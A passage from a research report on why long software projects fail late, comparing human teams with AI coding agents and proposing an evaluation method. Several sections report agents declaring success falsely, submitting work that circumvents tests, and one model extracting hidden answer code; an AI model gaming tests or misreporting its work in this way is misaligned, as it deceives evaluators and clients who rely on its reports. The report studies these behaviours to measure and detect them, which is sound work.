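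Their data rule out a hundredfold increase in fix time before delivery in projects like these, but they are much weaker evidence that delay does not lengthen fixes at all. Defects from all three phases in the table took longer to fix when found in integration tests than in the first review, and requirements defects took about two and a half times as long. The statistical tests also ignored small differences, and fix times varied so widely that even a moderate increase would have been hard to confirm. The slowest tenth of requirements defects took at least 42 minutes each to fix when found in a review and at least 126 minutes when found in a system test.

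The study's averages may also hide time-consuming defects. The study divided the time spent on each piece of checking or testing by the number of defects found, so one defect that took all day could go unnoticed among ten that took minutes.

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, which includes personal reviews and group inspections throughout development, and developers removed 44% of the defects before coding began. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, which is too short to build several years of work on a mistaken requirement. The data also end at delivery, whereas the ratios from Toshiba and IBM compare early defects with those found after delivery.

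The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the effort needed to fix a mistake depends on how much work has been built on it, and delay matters only because people usually keep building. The human figures would then be hard to apply to agents. An agent may write more code on top of a mistake in one afternoon than a small team would in a month, so a delay of even a few hours could make the mistake much harder to fix.

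Either way, the 90% syndrome doesn't depend on late corrections taking more work than early ones. In the worked example they take no more work, but the project still stalls because each round of corrections requires another full test.

### Causes that people and agents share

Hidden defects are the clearest cause of late failure that people and AI agents share. Rattlesnake's design counted as finished until the prototype failed. Similarly, the WebAssembly interpreter in SWE-Marathon passed the agent's own tests and then failed the official ones. In both cases, the earlier checks couldn't detect the faults that mattered, and suitable tests came only later. Both failures can be explained without assuming that the workers got worse over time.

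Early commitments also cause trouble for both people and agents. Ford and Sterman asked four people on the Python project how much of the chip's design could be done before the product definition was complete. The marketing representative and the product architect thought the designers could start when few specifications were ready, but the designer and the design manager said they needed most of them. Work based on partial specifications may have to be redone when the rest arrive, as the code-search agent's was when the client asked for structural search. Laban and colleagues found the same problem in models that answered before they had the whole request.

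An experienced designer knows that more specifications are coming and can ask what they are likely to contain, whereas the agents in SlopCodeBench had no warning of later ones.

### Causes that may not carry over

Fatigue may make a programmer less careful in the eighth hour of work than in the first. A language model's parameters don't change during a run, so the same input gives the same chances of each output however long the agent has been working. If an agent gets worse, the cause must be something that did change, such as its history, its code or its remaining budget. Replacing a long history with a short, accurate one can therefore restore an agent's performance in a way that tidy notes cannot restore a tired programmer's. The human studies here provide little evidence about fatigue. Altmann and colleagues ran sessions of only half an hour, and they point out that an interruption can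 help when a person's attention has started to drift.

*Incentives and concealment.* The managers in the liars' club hid problems to avoid blame and protect their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, but it can still report success when it has failed. Some agents in SWE-Marathon also tried to cheat, and training that rewards an agent for passing tests might encourage this. The agent with the WebAssembly interpreter confidently reported success by mistake, because it relied on its own faulty test script. A manager who reads only the final report can't distinguish such a mistake from deliberate concealment.

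*Memory.* Self-conditioning works almost in the opposite way to a human memory failure, though the two are easily confused. The students in the UNRAVEL experiments made errors because they no longer knew which step they had just done, and showing them that step would surely have helped. In the running-sum experiments, the model had access to everything it had done, and it did worse because that record contained mistakes. Hiding the record improved its performance.

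Both people and agents sometimes repeat steps they have already done. The students often redid the last step after an interruption, and some agents in SWE-Marathon issued the same command many times in a row. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the agents, because they would normally have had their recent commands in context, while the students had no record of the step.

Chung and colleagues' web agents are a closer parallel to interruptions, because they had to resume a task after a long record of unrelated ones. Many of the agents never got back to the task, whereas the students recovered after one step. The comparison is rough because the students typed two to four characters, while the agents received far more unrelated material and started on a different website.

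Compaction is probably the closest thing to forgetting, because the agent loses part of its record. If the summary leaves out which files the agent has already changed, the agent is much like a student who can't remember whether the last step was R or A. Unlike the student, it may be able to check the files.

Agents may make something like a postcompletion error when they stop as soon as the main feature works and leave out the remaining instructions. The human explanation may not apply to them, because the instructions are usually still in their context. One could test this by moving the forgotten instruction before the main feature, much as the redesigned cash machines do with the card. If agents then follow it more often, order matters for them too; if not, the number of instructions is a more likely cause.

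### How people avoid or soften late failure

Python's team missed its deadline by 30 weeks but still delivered a chip. A benchmark with a fixed time limit would have counted that as a failure. Late failure in the project studies mostly means late delivery, whereas an agent that fails in SWE-Marathon gets no credit. Comparing the two failure rates directly would therefore overstate how often people would finish under the same rules.

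But people also finish long projects partly because they can change the rules. After work on Python had begun, the team decided to design the chip as two components instead of one. The teams that Menzies and colleagues studied met at least once a week to compare their progress with the plan and revise it. Dörner's volunteers could also abandon a measure that had stopped working, if they noticed in time.

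People also discuss a problem before they try to fix it. When a test engineer finds a short circuit in a prototype chip, the engineer and the designers first work out where it is and what it affects. When a specification is ambiguous, the designers ask the marketing staff to clarify it. These discussions make a wrong correction less likely, though Ford and Sterman count them among the causes of delay. The agents in FeatureLoop had a limited version of this help from a simulated user who reported failures, and they completed more tasks with it than without it.

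Sometimes the best response to a late problem is to renegotiate the requirement. A programmer who had built the plain-text search program might tell the client that structural search would need a rewrite, and ask whether matching simple calls would do for now. If the client agreed, the patch that failed the agent's tests would be acceptable. If not, the client might allow another two weeks for the parser.

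None of these studies measures how many failures people avoid in this way. Renegotiation is also unlikely to explain the low κ of METR's contractors, because they generally worked from the same fixed instructions as the agents.

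## Large software projects built by agents

People often finish long projects because they can move a deadline or change what they are building. Agents on large projects can get similar help, since an engineer usually designs their tests and instructions and may change both when the work stalls. Reports of such projects are therefore evidence of what agents and engineers can do together, even when nobody edits the code by hand.

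### A compiler that became hard to extend

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

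Each agent claimed a task, worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes. The harness then started a new session with no memory of the last one. An average session cost about $10 and added 50 lines to the final program.

Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones frequently. A long conversation is an unlikely cause, because each session started afresh. But the program had grown, which gave each new feature more to conflict with. The remaining problems were probably also harder, because the agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem first. Carlini gives no count of regressions over time, so his report isn't enough to separate these explanations.

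Carlini responded by running tests automatically on every change and blocking changes that broke existing code. By default, the test program had run only a random 1% or 10% of the tests to save time. An agent using the 10% sample would miss nine in ten changes that broke a single test. Blocking such changes protects the program, but the agent still has to find a version of the feature that breaks nothing. Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because features and bug fixes kept breaking existing code.

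For example, the agents' compiler needed to produce 16-bit code to start Linux on x86 processors, but its output was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The compiler therefore uses GCC, an established C compiler, for this part. It also had no reliable assembler or linker of its own, which are the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

Carlini had one agent merge duplicated code and another criticize and restructure the design, but the regressions still occurred, so neglect of code quality does not obviously explain them. Similarly, in SlopCodeBench, prompts about code quality made the programs cleaner without raising their scores.

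In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviews the project as an outside expert who built Clang, a rival to GCC. He found that the first major commit had already set out a standard compiler architecture, so the agents did not face the kind of late redesign that structural search forced on the code-search agent. But several choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and he concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well beyond its test suite. Its bug tracker appeared to confirm this. If he is right, the project ended with defects that its 99% pass rate did not reflect.

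Carlini also chose the project to find the model's limits, and kept going until he had nearly reached them. A project extended until the agents get stuck will always end in late failure. The earlier Opus 4.5 got stuck sooner, with a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This is the survival pattern, in which better agents fail later because they get past the early obstacles.

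### Hundreds of agents and one browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive was more modest, saying that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

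The first attempts failed early. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking a single agent to write a detailed plan for the browser and then repeatedly telling it to continue. The agent lost track of its work and often claimed to have succeeded when it was nowhere near done.

Cursor then gave a group of agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but the agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems. A group that works this way leaves the difficult work until the end.

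Separating the roles helped. Planners divided the project into tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. A separate judge makes sense because Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work, though the evaluator also tended to be lenient. Cursor later dropped the judge and had one agent plan, supervise, merge and decide when to stop. That agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare success too early. In the final design, planners wrote no code. They could hand parts of the project to other planners, and each worker sent a report to the planner that had requested the task.

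These repairs suggest that many of the failures came from how Cursor had organized the agents. But Cursor also changed models and prompts along the way and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of any one change.

*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports an outside check of the code that went back through about 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Recent changes had been added despite failing automated tests.

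Lin later explained that Cursor had tolerated errors on purpose. When every commit had to be correct, one small mistake stopped the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it at once. When some errors were allowed, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed "small and constant". The outside check is consistent with this. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits represent six minutes of work, and a project with a few errors always open might never compile cleanly. But Lin gives no measurements of the error rate, and even with a constant error rate, a browser that doesn't compile is unfinished.

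The project also ran into the code-search agent's problem in practice. The first simple browser left out JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, and its architecture was unsuitable for a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained modules. The change badly broke the code at first, but within days they had it mostly working again. With new instructions and plenty of computing power, the agents were able to recover from a poor early design.

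### Whether an existing program makes the difference

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, appears to have gone much better. In July 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reported that agents had moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is about 49,000 lines a day, seven times the compiler's rate. The engineer would have had to read 81 lines a minute for ten hours a day to review it all, so the supervision must have depended heavily on tests. Line count is a poor measure of success, though, since the browser grew about three times as fast as the Bun port. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, describes a rival browser that embedding-shapes built with a single agent. It took three days and 20,000 lines and could display web pages, although it was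 a much smaller project than Cursor's.

A port removes several causes of late failure. The old program's design already supports every feature, so the agents are unlikely to find near the end that they chose the wrong design. All the requirements are known at the start. The old program can also supply the right answer for any input, so many hidden defects show up as soon as someone compares the two programs' outputs. An existing test suite also exposes defects, but only in the cases it covers.

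The compiler project shows how much such a reference can help. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then wrote a tool that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down further. This let each agent work on a different bug. As with the voting method for the Tower of Hanoi, the job became manageable once the agents could check small pieces of it.

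Some files worked individually but failed together, so the agents had to search for faulty pairs as well as test files separately. They also couldn't produce small enough 16-bit code, even though GCC, their reference, could.

Besides building the browser, Cursor's agents moved the company's editor from one web framework, Solid, to another, React. Lin reports that this took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated tests but still needed careful review. The browser, by contrast, had no clean commit in the stretch that embedding-shapes tested. Unlike the browser, the editor project began with a working program, and the two projects also differed greatly in difficulty.

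Agents can sometimes succeed without the old source code if the specification is precise. In July, Lin compared Cursor's older system with a redesigned one on building SQLite, a database, from its documentation alone. Both systems had the same models and time budget, and neither could see the final tests. Hyrax's *Harness &gt; Model* (2026), a software vendor's account of the experiment, reports that the redesigned system passed every test with all four model combinations tested, at costs from $1,339 to $10,565. The 835-page documentation could specify many details that a short instruction to build a browser leaves open.

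A project built "from scratch" may also be partly a port of the original code, which the model learned during training. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Lattner believes that Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another compiler project, into Rust from what it had learned.

An existing implementation and test suite could plausibly explain the difference between Bun and the browser, but the two projects were six months apart, probably used different models, and Bun had an engineer supervising throughout. A fair test would give the same agents the same project under four conditions: with the old code and its tests, with only the code, with only the tests, and with neither. The agents would need a full written specification in every condition, and the final tests would have to stay hidden from them.

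### Working code and rejected research

Research projects often have no test suite to check whether a result is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

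Each part of the work could succeed while the whole failed, because an experiment can run correctly without answering the question. If the agents chose a poor experiment early on, all the code they wrote for it could work and the result would still be worthless. This would be delayed exposure, because the authors' judgment would be the first check able to detect the mistake. It could also be a hard ending, in which drawing a sound conclusion was harder than the engineering. Two cases can't settle this, and the authors may have judged the results partly by how closely they resembled their own approach.

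Expert judgment can catch such mistakes earlier. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found that a calculation was physically invalid even though it had passed its numerical tests. Without the physicist, the agent would have had no reason to stop building on that calculation.

### What project reports leave out

Developers usually choose which of these projects to report, and a company has little reason to describe one that produced nothing. Cursor also had a product to promote, since by February it was offering long-running agents to paying customers (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026). Still, Cursor's reports are unusually open about failed designs, and Carlini lists more of the compiler's faults than many reviewers would have.

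Human help is harder to account for. Lin says the browser system needed no intervention once it had started. That may be true of the week-long run, but people redesigned the harness, changed the instructions and banned certain software libraries before and between runs. Carlini likewise let the agents write the code but spent most of his own effort on their tests and environment. The $20,000 covers only the model, so if the new tests saved the compiler from an earlier collapse, the cost of the human work on them isn't included.

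Such help makes late failure look rarer than it would be if agents worked alone. Choosing projects at the edge of what agents can do makes it look more common. The reports also define success differently. Malo and colleagues describe a set of applications that produced 12 code repositories in 12 days, but nobody has verified that the programs are complete or reliable, so counting them as 12 finished projects would be a mistake. A failure rate calculated from such a collection would mean very little.

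### Keeping a record of the project

Controlled trials can test some of the remedies that engineers use on such projects. Carlini's agents kept progress notes for later sessions, and Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate form of these notes in *StateHarness*. Their system has the agent record its current problem, past decisions, unfinished work and connections between files. It copies the latest entries into a short brief instead of having a model write a summary, as compaction does. It also searches for code, tests and documentation that a change might affect, reminds the agent to update its records, and sometimes starts a separate session to check for anything the agent has missed.

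The comparison was with ordinary Claude Code, using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same tasks:

| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring steps completed | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Whole refactoring chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Checks of related imports, calls and documentation passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Average score on five long terminal tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
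| Bugs fixed in ChainSWE | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Regressions in ChainSWE | 16 | 23 |

Most of these gains are small in absolute terms. The first four percentages fit a set of 17 chains with 86 steps. If so, StateHarness completed three more steps and one more chain. Multiplying the step success rates over about five steps per chain predicts that about 28% and 35% of chains would succeed, close to the actual results. The improvement in whole chains could therefore come entirely from doing each step a little better, without any special protection against damage that builds up.

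The clearest gain was that, after a refactoring, the agent more often updated the imports and documentation that depended on the changed code. This suggests that some defects arise because agents overlook the wider effects of a change. But the trial introduced the record and the search for affected files together, so the gain may have come from the search rather than the record. In ChainSWE, the agents with StateHarness also made 28% more tool calls and used 42% more recorded tokens.

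Regressions increased even as the agents fixed more bugs, so forgetting is unlikely to be the only reason agents break old features. In one case where StateHarness prevented regressions, the agent had made a broad change to sqlglot, a library that processes database queries. Plain Claude Code made a similar change, ran the tests for the new behavior and stopped, leaving ten regressions. StateHarness prompted its agent to rerun the tests for the files it had modified, and the agent found a failure and narrowed its change. That prompt could have had the same effect without any record of the project.

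In another task, the agent recorded that its compression program missed two targets and might need more tuning, but stopped without tuning the program further.

In the ChainSWE trial, Zou and colleagues also departed from the original benchmark by giving the agent all the bugs in a chain in one request and having it work in a single session. The trial therefore can't show whether a record helps an agent return to a project later, when the conversation is gone and the record should matter most.

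### Splitting the work among sub-agents

If long histories make agents worse, dividing a job among several agents should help, because each one sees less. According to The Decoder, Cursor says its large groups of agents benefit more from this division of context than from working in parallel. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each attempt 354 tasks, once with sub-agents and once without. The model, instructions and time limit were the same in both conditions, and there were 2,124 runs in total.

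Sub-agents helped most on LoopsBench, which involves long projects with interdependent parts. Adding them raised the number of tasks completed, out of 28, from two to six for Claude Code and from six to seven for Codex, while Kimi Code completed seven either way. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of smaller bug fixes, Codex solved 71 of 100 tasks with or without sub-agents, but adding them lowered Claude Code's total from 83 to 59 and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59.

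The LoopsBench result gives only weak support to the idea that shorter histories prevent late failure. Claude Code solved four tasks with sub-agents that it didn't solve without them, and there were no tasks that it solved only without them. If each of the four had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight. Codex's results on the smaller tasks show how much outcomes can vary, since it solved nine tasks only with sub-agents and nine others only without them.

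Sub-agents also used far more computing. On LoopsBench, Codex used 4.5 times as many tokens with sub-agents and completed only one more task. A better comparison would let a single agent spend the same number of tokens on extra attempts or checks. Average running time also rose with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and found coordination problems in 650. The most common were using up the time or token budget on too many sub-agents, stopping sub-agents before they had finished, and overwriting another agent's work. Some of these runs still passed every test, so the counts don't measure how often coordination problems caused failure.

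In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent split the work on 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two sub-agents reported back before the deadline, when the harness stopped the other 18. The submitted program lacked some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests. The run failed because the main agent left no time to combine the sub-agents' work, not because any sub-agent had to deal with a long history or a decaying codebase.

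## How to evaluate an agent on a long software project

Reports like those on the compiler and the browser rarely show how often the same agents would finish a similar project, or why they fail. Peng and colleagues argue that these two questions need different tests. A manager deciding whether to delegate a project wants to know how often the whole system finishes under realistic conditions. To find out why it fails, a researcher has to restart it from saved states and change one thing at a time.

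The best choice of projects depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the agent's success rate or explain its failures. If the evaluator can do 60 full runs and the agent finishes 30% of the time, one run on each of 60 projects measures the success rate to within about 12 percentage points. Six runs on each of ten projects measure it only to within about 22 points if outcomes on the same project have a correlation of 0.5, because repeated runs of one project reveal little about other projects. But explaining a failure takes many runs of the same project, because a single run can't show whether the agent was unlucky or could not have finished the project.

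Peng and colleagues propose the horizon residual, which compares full runs with a prediction from separate tests of each stage, followed by experiments to find the cause of any difference. Published studies have used each part of this procedure, but they found none that combined them all.

### Stages, tests and failures

A stage needs a condition for passing, such as "the program finds nested calls in all six languages", not just a number of turns. The evaluator should write down the stages, their tests and their dependencies before any runs.

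One objection to the residual is that it depends on how the evaluator divides the project. In the example of the four repairs, the agent passes each one 80% of the time when it starts from correct code but completes all four in only 10% of full runs, which gives a residual of 1.41. If the evaluator instead tests the repairs in pairs, and the agent passes each pair half the time because the first repair sometimes damages the second, the prediction is 25% and the residual is 0.92. If the whole project counts as one stage, the residual is zero by definition. The residual therefore misses damage that occurs within a large stage, but very small stages give the agent a plan it should have made itself. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable divisions. A sensible first division is by the requests a real client might make.

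The tests should be cumulative. For EvoCode-Bench, Shen and colleagues had two reviewers check that each test followed from a current requirement and that a competent program could pass it even if built differently from the reference.

Shen and colleagues also considered letting agents continue after a failed round, but decided against it because a broken build can spoil later rounds and hide the original cause. That is a good reason to leave the later results out of the main score, but the run can still continue. If the agent gets no test results and the next request arrives whether or not its work passed, the run up to the first failure is the same as under fail-stop scoring. The evaluator can calculate the fail-stop score from the record and also see whether the agent ever repairs the damage. Stopping at the first failure does save money, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing each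 stage would attempt an average of only 6.5 stages of a ten-stage project.

Partial credit is useful as a second score, since a client would usually rather have nine working features than two. It should count requirements instead of tests, so that a feature with 200 tests doesn't outweigh one with three. An evaluation could also measure how long a person would need to finish the agent's work. METR (2025) estimated an average of 42 minutes for 15 code changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do such tasks from scratch.

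### Choosing the reference state and the budget

A reference state can contain preparation for later requests, like the early parser in the code-search example. To measure how much this helps the agent, the evaluator can use two reference versions, one by an engineer who has read every request and one by an engineer who receives the requests one at a time. The two versions can give residuals with opposite signs. Suppose the agent finishes 20% of full runs, and the stage tests predict 35% from the first version and 18% from the second. The residuals are 0.56 and −0.11. Peng and colleagues would report the range and draw no firm conclusion about whether full runs do worse than predicted. That seems right, but the two results together suggest that the agent lacked foresight and that its code was otherwise about as easy to extend as an engineer's.

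Separate tests can also give the agent more resources. If each of ten tests has a one-hour limit and the full run has a ten-hour limit, the agent can spend four hours of the full run on the first stage and run out of time on the last. Peng and colleagues recommend making the comparison both ways where possible, once with equal limits for each stage and once with equal totals.

Under a fixed token limit, an agent may fail late only because of how the evaluator counts tokens. SWE-Marathon (Desai et al.) found that models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens used. Most of the rest was material that the harness sent again with every call, such as instructions and earlier tool results. If the conversation continues throughout a project, this material grows, so the same number of tokens allows fewer actions at the tenth stage than at the first. Limiting time or newly written tokens instead avoids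 much of this problem. Evaluators should also keep the harness the same, since a typical GPT-5.5 run used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

### Changing one thing at a late stage

To find the cause of a positive residual, the evaluator can take runs that have passed the first seven stages and restart each from its saved copy in four ways:

| | Agent's own code | Reference code |
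|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept | The run continues unchanged | Only the code changes |
| Conversation cleared | Only the history changes | Both change |

A change that raises the pass rate at stage 8 points to the cause. If no change raises it, stage 8 is probably just hard for this agent. With 50 restarts of each kind, the evaluator has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 85%.

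An agent that keeps its conversation but gets new code will remember files that no longer exist. It needs a note explaining the change, and the agents in the other three groups should get notes of similar length. The same method works for other remedies, such as stricter tests or a warning about the time left. Peng and colleagues add that if a remedy applies to the whole run, the evaluator has to repeat the stage tests with it, because it may help there too.

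### How many runs are enough

Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the residual:

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − q(i)) / (m(i) × q(i)) + (1 − P) / (m₀ × P)

Here q(i) is the pass rate at stage i from the reference state, m(i) is the number of tests of that stage, P is the success rate of full runs, and m₀ is the number of full runs.

In the four-repair example, suppose the evaluator tests each repair 50 times. Each repair adds 0.2 / (50 × 0.8), or 0.005, to the variance, so all four add 0.02. Fifty full runs with a 10% success rate add 0.9 / (50 × 0.1), or 0.18. The total variance is 0.20, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root, or 0.88. The residual is therefore 1.41 plus or minus 0.88, so the agent finishes between 1.7 and 10 times less often than predicted. With 200 full runs, the margin shrinks to 0.50, and the range is 2.5 to 6.8 times.

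Extra stage tests would help much less. With 50 full runs, doubling the stage tests to 100 per repair only reduces the margin from 0.88 to 0.85. Most of the uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only about five of the 50 succeed.

With 20 full runs, there is a 12% chance that none succeeds, in which case the residual has no finite value. The evaluator should decide in advance what to report if that happens. From 20 failures, the evaluator could still conclude that the true success rate is probably below 14%, well short of the predicted 41%.

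The formula assumes that runs are independent. When the runs cover several projects, Peng and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, since runs of the same project tend to succeed or fail together.

### When the tests are wrong

An evaluator can follow this procedure perfectly and still get a false result if the tests are faulty. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in *DeepSWE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared test results with an AI judge's verdicts. The two differed in 1.4% of cases when people had written the tests for the purpose, and in 32.4% when the tests came from the project's original code changes. The judge may sometimes have been wrong, but the difference is a strong reason to write new tests.

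If the tests are equally unreliable in both parts of the experiment, and the evaluator applies them after every stage in both, the errors cancel out of the residual. They don't cancel if the evaluator tests full runs only once, at the end. In an extreme case where tests wrongly fail 32.4% of correct work, the prediction in the four-repair example would drop from 41% to 8.6%, because the error applies four times. The success rate of full runs would drop only from 10% to 6.8%, so the residual would fall from 1.41 to 0.24, hiding most of the real effect.

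Inherited tests can also create an effect that isn't real. They often depend on details of the developers' code, and an agent's program tends to differ more from that code with each stage. If the tests wrongly fail an extra 3% of stages on the agent's own code, nine later stages are enough to produce a residual of 0.27, even if the agent has done no damage.

Desai and colleagues check that their reference solution passes and that an agent which does nothing fails. Both checks are easy, but neither would catch a test that rejects a correct program with a different design. To find such tests, someone has to read a sample of failed submissions. At least in SWE-bench Verified, tests seldom reject good work. METR (2026) had maintainers, the people who look after a software project, review patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one of 27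 issues.

### When the agent cheats

Agents also pass tests by exploiting them. Desai and colleagues found at least one attempt to do so in 13.8% of 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained a way around the tests. None of these runs earned credit, but the audit could not detect cheating that left no trace. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, so how an evaluation treats cheating can affect which agent looks better.

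How cheating is counted can also greatly affect the result for a single agent. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

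Leaving those runs out removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks. How an evaluator treats such runs can also change the residual. Suppose an evaluator predicts from the stage tests that an agent will finish 35 of 100 full runs. The agent finishes 20 without cheating, passes 15 by cheating and fails 65. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20% and the residual is 0.56. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 35% and the residual is zero. If the evaluator drops the 15 runs, the rate is 24% and the residual is 0.40. A long run gives an agent more time to find a weakness in the tests, so cheating may well be more common in long runs than in the stage tests.

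The safest rule is to count cheating as failure in the main score and publish the other two results next to it. The instructions should state clearly what is forbidden, because METR believes the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good enough to use. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor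 would.

METR's smaller study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had harsher results. The agent passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but METR's reviewers examined 15 submissions and judged none ready to merge. Many lacked tests or documentation, though these gaps would not necessarily break a later stage. One of the four reviewed submissions that had passed the tests had a fault in its main function, which is closer to a hidden defect.

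A maintainer's approval is therefore a useful extra score but a poor condition for continuing a run. If a reviewer accepts good work 68% of the time, independently at each stage, only 2% of flawless ten-stage projects would get through. Having several reviewers judge the finished programs is better, with the reference versions mixed in to show how strict the reviewers are. Clear criteria may reduce the noise, but they take a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of mergeable code for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours building each task.

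### Adding people

To find out whether late failure is specific to agents, the evaluator has to give people the same project under the same rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, requires developers to state how much time any human participants had and what resources they could use. It warns that poorly supported participants will make human performance look too low.

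The participants should be people a client might plausibly hire for the job. For the code-search program, that means programmers who have used parsers before but haven't seen this code.

Hourly pay alone gives people no reason to hurry, and paying them only for success encourages them to quit when a stage looks hard. An hourly rate with a bonus for finishing the whole project is a reasonable compromise. METR similarly paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

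People need more hours than agents, so giving both the same time limit would be unfair. The evaluator can set a generous limit for each group, tell everyone what the limit is, and report the cost of each group's work.

Some people will drop out of a long project, and they are probably doing worse than those who stay. In *Think Fast* (2026), people got 495 of 733 problems right, and only the correct attempts were used to estimate how long the problems take. Excluding the other attempts may be acceptable for estimating time, but not for measuring success. Suppose 20 programmers start a project, eight finish, six fail and six drop out. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts dropouts as failures, 57% if the evaluator ignores them and 70% if the evaluator assumes they would all have finished. The evaluator should report all three rates and ask people why they left.

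People and agents should see the same tests, get the same failure reports and have the same chances to correct their work. If people can ask the client what a request means, agents should be able to ask too.

AI tools also complicate the comparison with people. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, reports that METR could not complete a follow-up to its productivity study because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Programmers who agree to work without it for a whole project may be unusual. Partly restricting AI use makes the results hard to interpret. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let participants consult AI tools but told them not to rely on AI exclusively, so its human results may include some AI work. Adding a third group of people who use AI freely would at least show what difference the tools make.

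People remember their first attempt, so measuring a horizon residual for them would require new programmers for every stage test, which would cost too much in most cases. The human group can show whether people finish more often than agents and where they first go wrong, but usually not why.

### A design for a ten-stage project

An evaluator can extend the code-search task to ten requests. After structural search, the client asks in turn for structural replacement, search rules stored in a file, an option to skip comments, a mode that searches only changed files, and a different way of counting columns.

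1. Write the requests, tests, limits and rules about cheating before any runs. Check that the reference code passes, that an agent which does nothing fails, and that an agent told to cheat gets caught.
2. Have one engineer build a reference version after reading all ten requests, and another build one while receiving them one at a time.
3. Run a small pilot and adjust the stages until the agent passes about 90% of them from the reference code. The predicted success rate for full runs is then 35%. At 80% per stage it would be 11%, and at 50% it would be 0.1%, which is too low for full runs to reveal anything.
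4. Test the first stage 50 times, and each later stage 50 times from each reference version. Calculate both predictions before starting the full runs.
5. Do 200 full runs with the conversation kept, the hidden tests applied after every stage and no results shown to the agent. Let runs continue after a failure, and save the code and conversation at each stage.
6. Take 50 runs that passed the first seven stages and restart each at stage 8 in the four ways described above.
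7. Have reviewers judge a sample of the finished programs without knowing who wrote them, and have someone read a sample of the failures for errors in the tests.
8. Give 20 programmers the same requests, tests and feedback.
9. Report the share of runs that finished, the first failures by stage, both residuals with their margins, the three ways of counting cheating, and the cost.

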